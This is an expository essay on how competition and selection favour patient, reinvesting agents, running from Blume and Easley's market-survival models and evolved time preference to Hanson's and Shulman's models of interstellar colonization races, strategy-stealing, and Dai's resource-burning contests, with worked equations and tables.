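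Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use an example to show how fast this can happen. An investor's yearly discount factor, β, is the weight it gives to satisfaction a year from now relative to the same satisfaction today. An investor whose satisfaction is the logarithm of its spending spends a share 1 − β of its wealth each year and reinvests the rest. If two such investors earn the same returns, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's is multiplied by β₁/β₂ each year.

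Suppose one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. The first spends 1% of its wealth every year and the second spends 2%. After 1,000 years the patient investor's wealth, relative to the other's, has risen by a factor of

(0.99/0.98)^1000 ≈ 26,000.

If the two investors start with equal wealth and together consume a constant yearly output, the impatient one consumes two-thirds of it at first. They consume equal amounts after 68 years, and after 1,000 years the impatient one consumes about one part in 13,000. The patient investor has spent something every year, so competition in this model works against spending more than one's rivals, but not against all spending. A newcomer with a discount factor of 0.999 would, however, gain on the patient investor by a factor of about 8,500 every thousand years.

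The impatient investor spends early because it prefers to, so doing so is not a mistake. Its shrinking share of wealth reduces its later spending only because total output is limited. If each investor earned 5% a year on its own capital, whatever the other did, the impatient investor's capital would grow by 2.9% a year and it would spend more every year, even as its share of all wealth approached zero.

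Accurate beliefs help an investor too. When investors can bet on events, Blume and Easley's survival index for each of them is

ln β − Σ p_s ln(p_s/q_s),

where p_s is the true probability of event s and q_s is the investor's estimate. The sum is zero if the estimates are right and grows as they get worse. In the long run, anyone whose index is below the highest one loses everything. The table shows the index for three investors who bet on a fair coin once a year.

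| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.015 |
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

A patient investor who is slightly wrong about the coin's odds drives out a less patient one who is right, but a large enough error outweighs the extra patience.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in complete markets, where people can bet on every event, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. The proof assumes that total output is limited and that the first unit of spending is extremely valuable whatever happens, which excludes agents who value every unit of spending equally.

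If output keeps growing, the outcome depends on both the discount rate δ and η, which measures how quickly satisfaction levels off as spending rises. Blume and Easley's equations imply that when output grows at rate g, the investor with the lowest δ + ηg takes over. At 2% growth, an investor with δ = 2% and η = ½ scores 3%, while one with δ = 1% and η = 2 scores 5%. The first investor wins despite discounting more, because it gains more from the larger sums it can spend later and so saves more.

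In Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, each trader follows a fixed rule for saving and betting. The winner is a trader who saves at the highest rate and divides their bets according to the true odds, as the Kelly rule requires. Perfectly rational traders can lose to irrational ones whose rules come closer to this. Blume and Easley also describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms spend by paying dividends to their owners. A firm that maximizes the expected discounted value of its dividends is almost certain to fail eventually, while firms with other policies have some chance of lasting forever.

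### The patience that evolution produces

Models of evolved time preference also include consumption, but its value in them is what it adds to the number of descendants. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found that selection favours people who follow the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest consumption that can be sustained across generations. For instance, if 1% more capital raises output by a third of a percent, the golden rule is to save a third of output. People who follow the rule act as if they gave equal weight to every generation's satisfaction per head, and the population reaches the largest size the environment can support.

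Actual saving does not fit this well. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) notes that developed Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, and that Asian countries come closer.

Sexual reproduction might explain some of the impatience. When a mother saves for her newborn, the child uses the resources about a generation later and carries only half of her genes. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, concluded that money lent at the long-run interest rate should double once per generation, or grow about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, showed that this figure does not follow, because it depends on a kind of transfer between generations that need not occur. Robson and colleagues also point out that the argument gives different rates for mothers of different ages. If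 the child uses the resources when it reaches the mother's current age, the rate is 2.8% a year for a mother of 25 and 2.3% for a mother of 30. In their own model, sexual reproduction may even increase patience, because parents put more into their own survival.

Mortality is also too low to explain people's impatience, at about 1% a year for ten-year-old hunter-gatherers and 4% for sixty-year-olds, and population growth added almost nothing to it for most of prehistory. Robson and colleagues suggest that young adults are impatient because they expect to have more resources later, and that older adults are more patient than their death rates imply because they expect to have less. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) examines another possible cause, year-to-year changes in survival rates that affect everyone at once. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences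 and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2010) predicts that discount rates are high in childhood, lower in the middle of life and high again in old age.

These models disagree about how patient people should be, but in all of them selection favours consumption only if it leads to more descendants. People nevertheless spend heavily on art, stories and honour. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that people want such things because wanting them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That may explain how people came to value these things for their own sake, but acting on those values may not help anyone reproduce in future.

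### Patient agents with any values

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection need not favour agents who want descendants for their own sake. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of itself. If the first starts creating happy people at once while the second expands, the first will end up with a small share of the resources. An agent that foresees this will expand too, and use its share to create happy people later. This is the idea behind strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's way of gaining resources while keeping one's own terminal values.

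The two agents behave alike while they compete, so selection favors neither over the other, but it favors both over an agent that cares only about the next ten years and spends accordingly. Christiano therefore concluded that "What natural selection selects for is patience", and that it does not otherwise favor particular values.

This argument applies only to agents that can work backwards from a distant goal to what they should do now. Most animals cannot do this, so selection had to give them drives to eat, mate and protect their young, which lead to reproduction without planning. Christiano thought that many organizations have the same weakness. An organization that values growth for its own sake expands easily, while one that wants growth only as a means finds it hard to expand without compromising its aims.

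The argument also works only if agents pass on their values intact. Human children form their own values, and a foundation that must keep hiring staff drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. Christiano expected machine intelligence to change this, because its makers could set the values of the next generation directly.

Passing on a fund's purpose imperfectly has the same effect as spending. If each generation of managers keeps 95% of a fund on its original purpose, only 36% still serves that purpose after 20 generations. Agents who want only to expand suffer less from such drift, because successors who expand more slowly lose ground to those who do not. This selection does not restore a fund's original purpose. Patience can drift too, and if rich people's heirs are no more patient than anyone else's, patient people will be richer on average but will never own everything.

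Christiano went on to argue that the future would probably be good. Most people's long-term values, on this view, are close enough to Christiano's own that a future shaped by them would be only modestly worse, perhaps by a factor of ten. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that people with terrible aims can be patient too. To show what could happen, Crawford uses the replicator equation,

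dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄),

where x_i is a group's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. In one example, patient people with good values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group grows to about 20% after eight or nine periods, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. By period 20 it is down to about 1%. Crawford chose these rates for illustration, so the example shows only that patience does not protect good values from a faster-growing rival.

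Crawford also doubts that people who care about the distant future will have more influence on it than people who do not. Those who care may hesitate to take drastic action because they worry about the consequences and are unsure that their values are right. Someone with only short-term aims may have no such doubts, and can still change institutions or the climate for centuries. This is a good objection to the claim that patient people will shape the future, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim about resources, because changing the world does not by itself leave a short-sighted ruler with wealth to spend later.

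### Would descendants want only descendants?

Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, used the models of Blume and Easley and of Hansson and Stuart to predict that our distant descendants would be very patient and averse to risk. Hanson's later essay, *On Evolved Values*, argues that evolution has given humans a mess of habits and desires that once led to reproduction. If conditions keep changing, a creature that knows it wants descendants, and works out how to get them, should do better than one that relies on those old desires. Hanson therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply want more descendants, whether biological or artificial.

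Social rules do not remove this pressure. Hanson argues that if a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over the government. It is also not enough for a value to spread for a while. Someone who makes the colour purple more popular but has fewer successors as a result leaves fewer people to promote purple in the next generation.

Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. This would work only until the civilization met another that had kept evolving, and Hanson fears that a civilization without change would slowly decay. Hanson allows that maximizing reproduction might happen to serve other values in some stable situations, but expects such situations to be hard to maintain.

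Christiano and Hanson agree that agents who spend early will lose out. They disagree about whether an agent with other aims can keep up, for as long as competition lasts, with one that wants only descendants. In principle it can if it plans well and spends nothing, but in practice it may lose a little wealth by guarding its aims against drift or making an occasional early purchase. After 10,000 years, losing even 0.1% of its wealth a year would leave it with less than a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise have had. Hanson's prediction therefore becomes more plausible the longer selection continues.

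### Threats, closed markets and mistakes

Patience can make an agent easier to threaten. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models a population of farmers, who grow wheat, and sheriffs, who live partly off the farmers. Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat. A farmer eats some of it and sows the rest. A sheriff who meets a farmer can see how patient the farmer is. The sheriff invests some wheat in the means of punishment and demands some of the harvest. If the farmer refuses, the sheriff punishes the farmer later. The farmer also benefits from meeting a sheriff, for example by being protected. A person's number of successors depends on the total wheat they get, regardless of when they get it.

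An impatient farmer sows too little but cares less about future punishment, so the sheriff cannot demand as much. Suppose sowing k bushels yields √k, a sheriff who invests k can destroy 1.5√k, and protection is worth one bushel. The equations give these results for farmers who face fully patient sheriffs.

| | Fully patient farmer | Farmer with a discount factor of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Bushels the sheriff demands | 1.13 | 0.28 |
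| Farmer's total without a sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Farmer's total with a sheriff | 1.13 | 1.91 |

The impatient farmer does better when sheriffs make up more than about 7% of the population. If farmers can have any degree of patience, the population settles at about 9% sheriffs, and the farmers' average discount factor is 0.72. Sheriffs evolve to be fully patient, because patient sheriffs invest more in punishment and can demand more. Levine and colleagues point out that the population as a whole would produce most if the farmers were patient and the sheriffs impatient.

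The result depends on sheriffs being able to see how patient a farmer is. If they could not, they would make the same demand of everyone, and patient farmers would win by sowing more. Even when patience is visible, the impatient farmer gains by being known to ignore threats. A patient farmer who could make a binding public promise never to pay would do better still, with 2.25 bushels. The model therefore shows that patient owners can lose out if they cannot make such promises, not that spending early is an advantage in itself.

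Investors with wrong beliefs can also survive when they cannot bet on every event. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles in value each period. One knows this, and the other thinks it triples. Both have η = ½, so a higher expected return makes them save more. The first saves 25% of its wealth and the second 37.5%. Since both earn the true return, the mistaken investor's wealth grows by half each period relative to the other's, and after ten periods the well-informed investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth. With a wider choice of assets, the well-informed investor could bet against the other and win. The mistake helps the investor only by making it spend less, which fits the general pattern.

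In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2011) found that investors with mistaken beliefs can survive even in complete markets. The standard model uses one number, η, for both dislike of risk and reluctance to postpone spending. Borovička let these vary separately. If investors dislike risk strongly enough, risky assets pay a high extra return, and an over-optimistic investor who holds more of them can come to dominate the economy. For other values of the two parameters, investors with right and wrong beliefs can both survive indefinitely.

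*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that an investor can survive even when it is both less patient and less accurate than its rival. Coury and Sciubba start with two identical people who receive the same income every period and have no reason to trade. They then make one of them less patient and change that person's beliefs so that the two effects cancel. That person still does not want to trade at the market's prices, so both people keep consuming their own income forever. This is an exception to the rule that heavier spenders vanish, and it arises because the rival never gets a chance to buy the spender's income. The impatient households in Mitra and Sorger's model keep their wages for a similar reason.

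### How much spending selection allows

Without a protected income, an agent's fate depends on how much more it spends than its rivals and how long selection lasts. If it earns the same returns as they do but spends an extra share c of its wealth each year, after T years it has (1 − c)^T times the wealth it would have had by matching their spending.

| Extra spending each year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
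|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively nothing |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Hanson makes a similar point about firms in *Long Views Are Competitive*. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably still be in business next year, but is much less likely to last for decades.

An agent that wants to spend on terminal values and keep its place among rivals that only reinvest must therefore either wait until selection has stopped, when rivals can no longer use their savings to take over its share, or spend so little that c multiplied by T stays well below one. For example, an agent that expects a thousand years of competition could spend 0.01% of its wealth a year and end up with about a tenth less than if it had spent nothing. If selection never stops, no constant rate of extra spending is low enough, and an agent that waits for selection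 to end never spends anything.

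## When competing civilizations would stop expanding and start spending

Selection for growth would end if there were nowhere left to grow. Several writers on the long-term future have considered this possibility for civilizations that spread from star to star, and have asked what resources would remain to spend after a race between them to expand.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists much as biologists model plants. A seed, which is a spacecraft that can build a colony, lands at a star and turns local material into working capital. The colony later uses that capital to launch more seeds, most of which fail on the way. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are those whose schedule of growing and launching moves it outward fastest.

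On average, only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches can survive to found another colony. If two survived, some colonists could get ahead of the rest by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther, even though more of their seeds would fail.

### When a colony should launch

Let R(s) be the resources of a colony that has been growing for a time s, and C the cost of one seed. Suppose that all seeds fly at speed v and that dangers on the way destroy them at a constant rate b per unit of distance, so that a fraction e^(−bx) survive a flight of length x. The colony launches R/C seeds, and one of them survives if

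(R/C) e^(−bx) = 1, or x = ln(R/C)/b.

Each generation takes a time s + x/v to advance a distance x. The time that the frontier needs per unit of distance is therefore

s/x + 1/v = bs/ln(R/C) + 1/v.

The length of the stay affects only the first term, which is smallest when ln(R/C)/s is largest. That happens when

R′/R = ln(R/C)/s.

The left side is the colony's current growth rate. The right side is its average growth rate over the stay, starting from the value of one seed. While the current rate is above the average, staying longer raises the average, so the colony should launch when the two rates are equal.

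Suppose that R = s³ and C = 1. The rule becomes 3/s = 3 ln(s)/s, so ln s = 1 and s ≈ 2.7. The colony launches about 20 seeds, and one survives. To apply this to the frontier, suppose that a unit of time is a century, seeds fly at 10% of the speed of light, and b is 0.1 per light-year.

| Stay at each star | Seeds launched | Length of each flight | Speed of the frontier, as a share of light speed |
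|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 8 | 21 light-years | 5.10% |
| 272 years | 20 | 30 light-years | 5.25% |
| 400 years | 64 | 42 light-years | 5.10% |
| 800 years | 512 | 62 light-years | 4.38% |

Colonists who stay 400 years at each star are less than 3% slower than the fastest. But when the fastest have gone 1,000 light-years, the slower ones are 29 light-years behind, almost the length of one flight, and the best stars are taken before they arrive.

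The launch rule doesn't depend on the speed of the seeds or the danger of the journey. More danger shortens the flights, but not the time a colony should stay before launching. The colony should stay longer if seeds take more resources to build. If each seed takes eight times as much, the colony should stay twice as long and still launch 20.

A colony whose resources keep growing at a constant proportional rate has no best time to launch, just as there was none for the owner whose capital grew faster than the discount rate. Hanson therefore finds that frontier colonists wait until local growth starts to slow. If the first colonists followed a similar strategy, our descendants would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed.

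Hanson also considered whether a colony should send some seeds early and keep growing. He found that, much as in bang-bang allocation, it should put everything into capital until its growth rate falls to the local discount rate, which reflects how quickly a seed loses value as its departure is delayed, and then turn nearly all its capital into seeds. The same stopping rule applies to an organism with no deadline, except that the colony can turn what it has already built, its equivalent of a body, into offspring.

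### Colonists who fall behind

Bad luck will leave some colonists behind the frontier. If they share their ancestors' preferences, they will keep trying to reach it. They will find fewer empty stars, so they will stay longer at each one and send out more but slower seeds. They will also accept worse stars, but not those where growth would be so slow that they would have little chance of catching up. If a launch uses up the resources that allowed fast growth, anyone who remains at the star will want to leave as soon as possible.

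Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Behind the frontier there would be few colonists and much unused, slow-yielding material. Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces.

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that selection would work in the opposite direction. They expected aggressive civilizations to destroy themselves with their weapons, so those that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to conquer it. Self-destruction could remove many expansionist civilizations, but one that survived and spread would be enough to start the race.

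Hanson's later account of the model, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, allows for more life behind the frontier. A colony that launches its seeds might leave a little capital behind, and the people who stay with it could stop competing and develop the star for their own purposes. Selection at the frontier works against this, but only weakly. In the example above, if every colony left 1% of its resources behind, the frontier would slow by about 0.16%. After 10,000 light-years, these colonists would trail rivals who left nothing by only 16 light-years, or about half the length of one flight.

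Most settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so these small remainders could determine how most of it was used. Hanson expects the aims of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary, because the race selects only for how fast their ancestors moved. He also assumes that conquering a developed colony takes more resources than it yields, so the first settlers could hold a star for a long time.

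The scenario depends on a long race with little coordination. Hanson also assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often and selection acts over many generations. Hanson gave these assumptions together at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

### Expanding now and spending later

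In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilization could take part in such a race and still have almost everything left to spend. Suppose two civilizations start near each other in an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives. The other is made up of locusts, agents that want only to expand. As in Christiano's example, the first can keep up by expanding now and creating happy people once it has reached the most distant galaxies it can.

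Carrying this plan could slow a spacecraft very little. A spacecraft that builds copies of itself and guides itself to other galaxies needs an artificial intelligence, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge. Shulman supposes that instructions for what to do at the end might add a billionth to this information, and might slow the craft by a trillionth once its engines, fuel and shielding are included. By the time the locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the civilization carrying the plan would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is much less than the random variation from collisions and the spacing of stars.

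If unclaimed resources extended forever, even this penalty would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower civilization would be a trillion light-years behind, and the locusts would have surrounded it. In our universe, however, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away ever faster, so a civilization can reach only a limited region. If the two civilizations start ten light-years apart and race across ten billion light-years, the penalty must be about one in a billion for the slower one to fall ten light-years behind.

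Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) puts the farthest reachable distance at about 15 billion light-years, for travel at the speed of light. A craft launched once at half that speed can reach only 4 billion light-years, because the expansion of space gradually slows it. That gives it access to about 2% of the volume reachable at the speed of light. If it stops every billion years to gather fuel and accelerate again, it can reach 7.5 billion light-years, or about 12% of the volume. Stopping to gather resources therefore helps slow travellers much more than those already close to the speed of light.

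After this cosmic deadline, a civilization can no longer gain territory but still has plenty of time to spend what it holds, whereas an annual plant can no longer make seeds after frost. Further growth loses value because there is nothing left to claim, so colonists who reach the last galaxies can start spending when they arrive. Colonies closer to home can start once nothing they launch or transmit could still help the frontier.

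Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources if they competed as hard as everyone else and used a star for their own purposes only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a spacecraft is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

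The plan must also survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expects this to be much easier for computers than for animals, because digital systems can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. One reader objected that a rare mutant that dropped the plan might do better and spread. But with a penalty of a trillionth and a limited distance, such a mutant would barely get ahead. The same reader doubted that anyone would pay to launch craft that create happiness far away. Shulman replied that the first launches would take a huge effort, and few people would support a fleet whose only purpose was to multiply.

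The one-in-a-trillion figure is a guess about the weight of instructions, and it covers only the disadvantage of carrying them. Locusts may gain more from their willingness to burn a whole star or galaxy for a slight advantage. Shulman answers that the other civilization would do the same early in the race, when a small gain in speed could secure many new colonies, and would stop as the universe filled up.

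### When copying a rival is not enough

Shulman's plan, like that of Christiano's patient agents, is a case of strategy-stealing. Christiano writes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that people can gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values, but a small group gains less from this than a large one. A minority therefore cannot always copy a majority's strategies, although a majority can copy a minority's. Groups with other values also cannot copy a manoeuvre that works only because a particular parliament's rules happen to favour one set of values.

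The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. He expects advanced AI to outcompete human labour, but points out that AI systems could still work for human aims. He then asks whether people with good aims would lose out even if they could direct such systems as they wished.

Carlsmith distinguishes competition that an enforceable agreement could end from competition that it could not. In an arms race, both sides may spend heavily on weapons although both would prefer smaller arsenals, and they can stop if they make an agreement and find a way to enforce it. An agent that wants to create happy lives and one that wants to make paperclips could similarly agree not to burn galaxies to expand faster, since each would have more left to use. A locust has no other use for the resources that an agreement would save, so it has no reason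 to accept one, even if everyone is good at negotiating.

Locusts are only one example of a rival that others may be unwilling to copy. An agent that refuses to lie cannot match a rival's deception without giving up something it values. The fastest way to expand might involve great suffering, or might be open only to those who do not check whether it does. People who want to keep fragile biological humans alive have something to defend that their rivals lack, and people who care whether their successors share their values must spend resources to keep those values from drifting.

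The main remedy Carlsmith sees is to prevent agents with such advantages from arising or becoming powerful. That could mean restricting reproduction, space settlement or the kinds of minds that anyone may create, over very long periods. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because a government that could enforce such rules might become a tyranny or end discovery. The rules also wouldn't protect against locusts from another civilization.

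The universe might still have value if locusts won. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and fight one another, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, their civilization would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith still thinks that unrestricted competition could plausibly turn out very badly, and that the best futures probably require limits on it.

### A threat that only one side can make

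The computer engineer Wei Dai argued against strategy-stealing more formally in a 2026 online exchange. In one of Dai's games, at most one of two players can win. Player A values its own win at 3 and B's win at 2. Player B values only its own win, at 3. If both lose, neither gets anything.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, and pressing gives B the same 60% chance of winning and 40% chance that both lose. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

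B would press if it got the chance, because that is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, compared with 1.5 for passing. A therefore has these choices:

| A's move | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Press | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass, after which B presses | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | 2 |

A surrenders, although both have the same button and A moves first. If A cared only about its own victory, it would press the button. A loses because it cares more than B does about avoiding the outcome in which nobody wins. A can copy B's moves, but making B's threat would harm A's own aims.

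Strategy-stealing works best when the total is fixed, so that one side's loss is the other's gain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that, once people can reliably align AI systems with their own aims, the contest would be close to this for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the distant future. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a physical catastrophe that destroyed everything. Dai thinks there would be more, because war could destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over, and even the threat of war would favour the side that minds destruction less.

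### Burning one galaxy to win another

Dai also used a simple contest to show how a race could waste resources. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of its holdings in the attempt, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. If A burns c_A and B burns c_B, A ends with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

Burning a little more raises A's share at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)² and costs one unit for each unit burned. A should stop when the two are equal:

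c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1.

B faces the same condition, so both burn the same amount c, and 1/(4c) = 1 gives c = 0.25. Each burns half of what it has, wins half of the new galaxy and ends with 0.75. If both had burned only a token amount, each would have ended with 1.

As with plants that overgrow one another to capture light, each player ignores the loss its effort causes the others. If n players own equal parts of the first galaxy, together they burn (n − 1)/n of it, so ten players would burn 90%. Shared aims reduce the waste. If each of two players values the other's holdings at half the value of its own, each burns 0.125 of the galaxy instead of 0.25.

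If B is a locust and burns all of its 0.5, A's condition becomes 0.5/(c_A + 0.5)² = 1, so A should burn about 0.21. A then wins 29% of the new galaxy and ends with about 0.59. A could also burn everything and win half, but it would end with only 0.5.

That changes when the new territory is worth more. If it is worth V galaxies, each of two ordinary players burns V/4, up to the 0.5 that it owns. Against a locust, the best amount to burn is √(V/2) − 0.5, again up to 0.5.

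| Value of the prize, in galaxies | Burned by each of two ordinary players | Burned by an ordinary player against a locust | Share won against the locust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

A new galaxy's value includes whatever it helps its owner win later. Early in a race, when one foothold may lead to many galaxies, an ordinary player should burn as much as a locust and will win as much. As less territory remains, it should burn less and let the locust take a growing share of what is left. Once the last prize is worth no more than half a galaxy, it should stop competing and keep what it has. This supports Shulman's claim that a patient civilization can keep up for most of the race, but keeping up may destroy much of what the civilization hoped to spend.

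How much they burn also depends on how much each extra unit helps. Suppose a player's share is proportional to c^m, where m is between 0 and 1, so a lower m means less advantage from burning more. With a prize of one galaxy, each ordinary player burns m/4 of a galaxy. Dai's contest has m = 1. If m is 0.01, each burns 0.5% of its holdings.

### How much would a race waste?

The dispute that followed in 2026 was largely about whether burning more resources wins more territory. Greenblatt thought a tiny fraction of the available resources could send an enormous number of craft at almost the maximum possible speed, so burning the rest would gain little.

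Sandberg's equations support this as far as speed is concerned. If a civilization turns a fraction f of its material into craft and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. The results below ignore the expansion of space and the fuel needed to slow down at the end.

| Share of material burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
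|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Each further increase in speed saves less time and leaves a tenth as much material to send. Dust and gas also damage fast craft. At about 99.7% of light speed, a solid cube a metre across would become hot enough to melt iron. Better shielding can let craft survive higher speeds, but at some speed extra energy stops helping.

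The energy needed is also small compared with what a civilization could reach. By Sandberg's estimates, the material of one solar system would be enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes of craft to each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light. Even if the craft went so fast that each needed 100 million times as much energy, a civilization would only have to gather material from a region a few hundred times wider.

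A short period of local growth can provide this energy. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group owns 80% of the material in its solar system and launches at once at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their material for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins if it spends between about 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so both should grow before they launch.

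Once both sides have reached the greatest practical speed, they may compete by sending more craft instead, each hoping that one of its own arrives first or survives when the others fail. Sandberg compares these craft to lottery tickets and notes that such a contest could use up any amount of resources. This resembles Dai's model, in which a player's share depends on how much it burns. Dai also argued in the exchange that rivals could probably gain by sending more colony ships and warships even when greater speed no longer helped.

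Competing civilizations would waste less if matter took a long time to turn into energy. One participant noted that most of the matter lies between a civilization's starting point and the edge of its reach. By the time settlers there have slowed down and gathered energy, the frontier may be too far away for them to help. Dai answered that settlers might convert stars into energy quickly by feeding them to small black holes. If nobody could fly much further than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, those settlers would also have new targets within reach.

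Another participant, who had studied the question during the previous year, once thought Hanson was probably right about the waste but now put the chance at about 30%. Hanson's papers do not estimate what fraction of resources a race would use up. They are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth of those resources, for instance if colonists used only the light that stars gave off during the race. The Sun turns less than a ten-millionth of its mass into light in a million years.

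The same participant doubted that selection would have time to produce locusts within a galaxy, because craft may be able to reach all of its stars in one or two flights. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described a similar plan, in which one solar system sends craft to every reachable galaxy and each craft then sends copies to the stars around it. With flights of 30 light-years, as in the earlier example, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes more than 3,000 generations. A type that leaves 1% fewer successors than its rivals in each generation would almost vanish in that time, but after two generations it would still be 98% as numerous as they are. Selection could be stronger between galaxies, where crossing the reachable universe may take more stops.

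Craft that gathered matter and built copies of themselves without stopping, as one writer has proposed, would increase the waste. They would have to bring everything they kept up to their own speed, and would push the rest backwards, making it harder for later arrivals to use. The writer expects competition to burn a large share of all reachable resources as fuel. But going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes three and a half times as much energy per craft and saves only about 9,000 years over a million light-years. A detour to collect more matter could take longer than that.

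These calculations make it unlikely that competition over speed alone would consume most of the universe. They are much less informative about competition in numbers or weapons, and the participant who gave Hanson's view a 30% chance thought extreme waste was plausible enough to deserve further study.

### Keeping what the race has won

A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible might settle its last galaxy and then wait a very long time before spending its resources. Sandberg cites work finding that the same resources could yield up to 10³⁰ times as much computation in the far future, when the universe is colder and computation takes less energy.

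A civilization can safely save resources only if rivals cannot take them. Sandberg assumes that they cannot, because defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their resources instead of surrendering them. That would deter an invader who wanted the resources, though perhaps not one who only wanted them destroyed. In a reply to Carlsmith's talk, one reader estimated about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestricted competition with locusts to lose about a fifth of the future's value.

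If attackers have the advantage, a civilization's savings are easy for others to take, so it has reason to use them early. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might rule out plans to draw energy from a star over trillions of years. The civilization could still use the star's resources quickly, but it would get much less from them than it would have by waiting.
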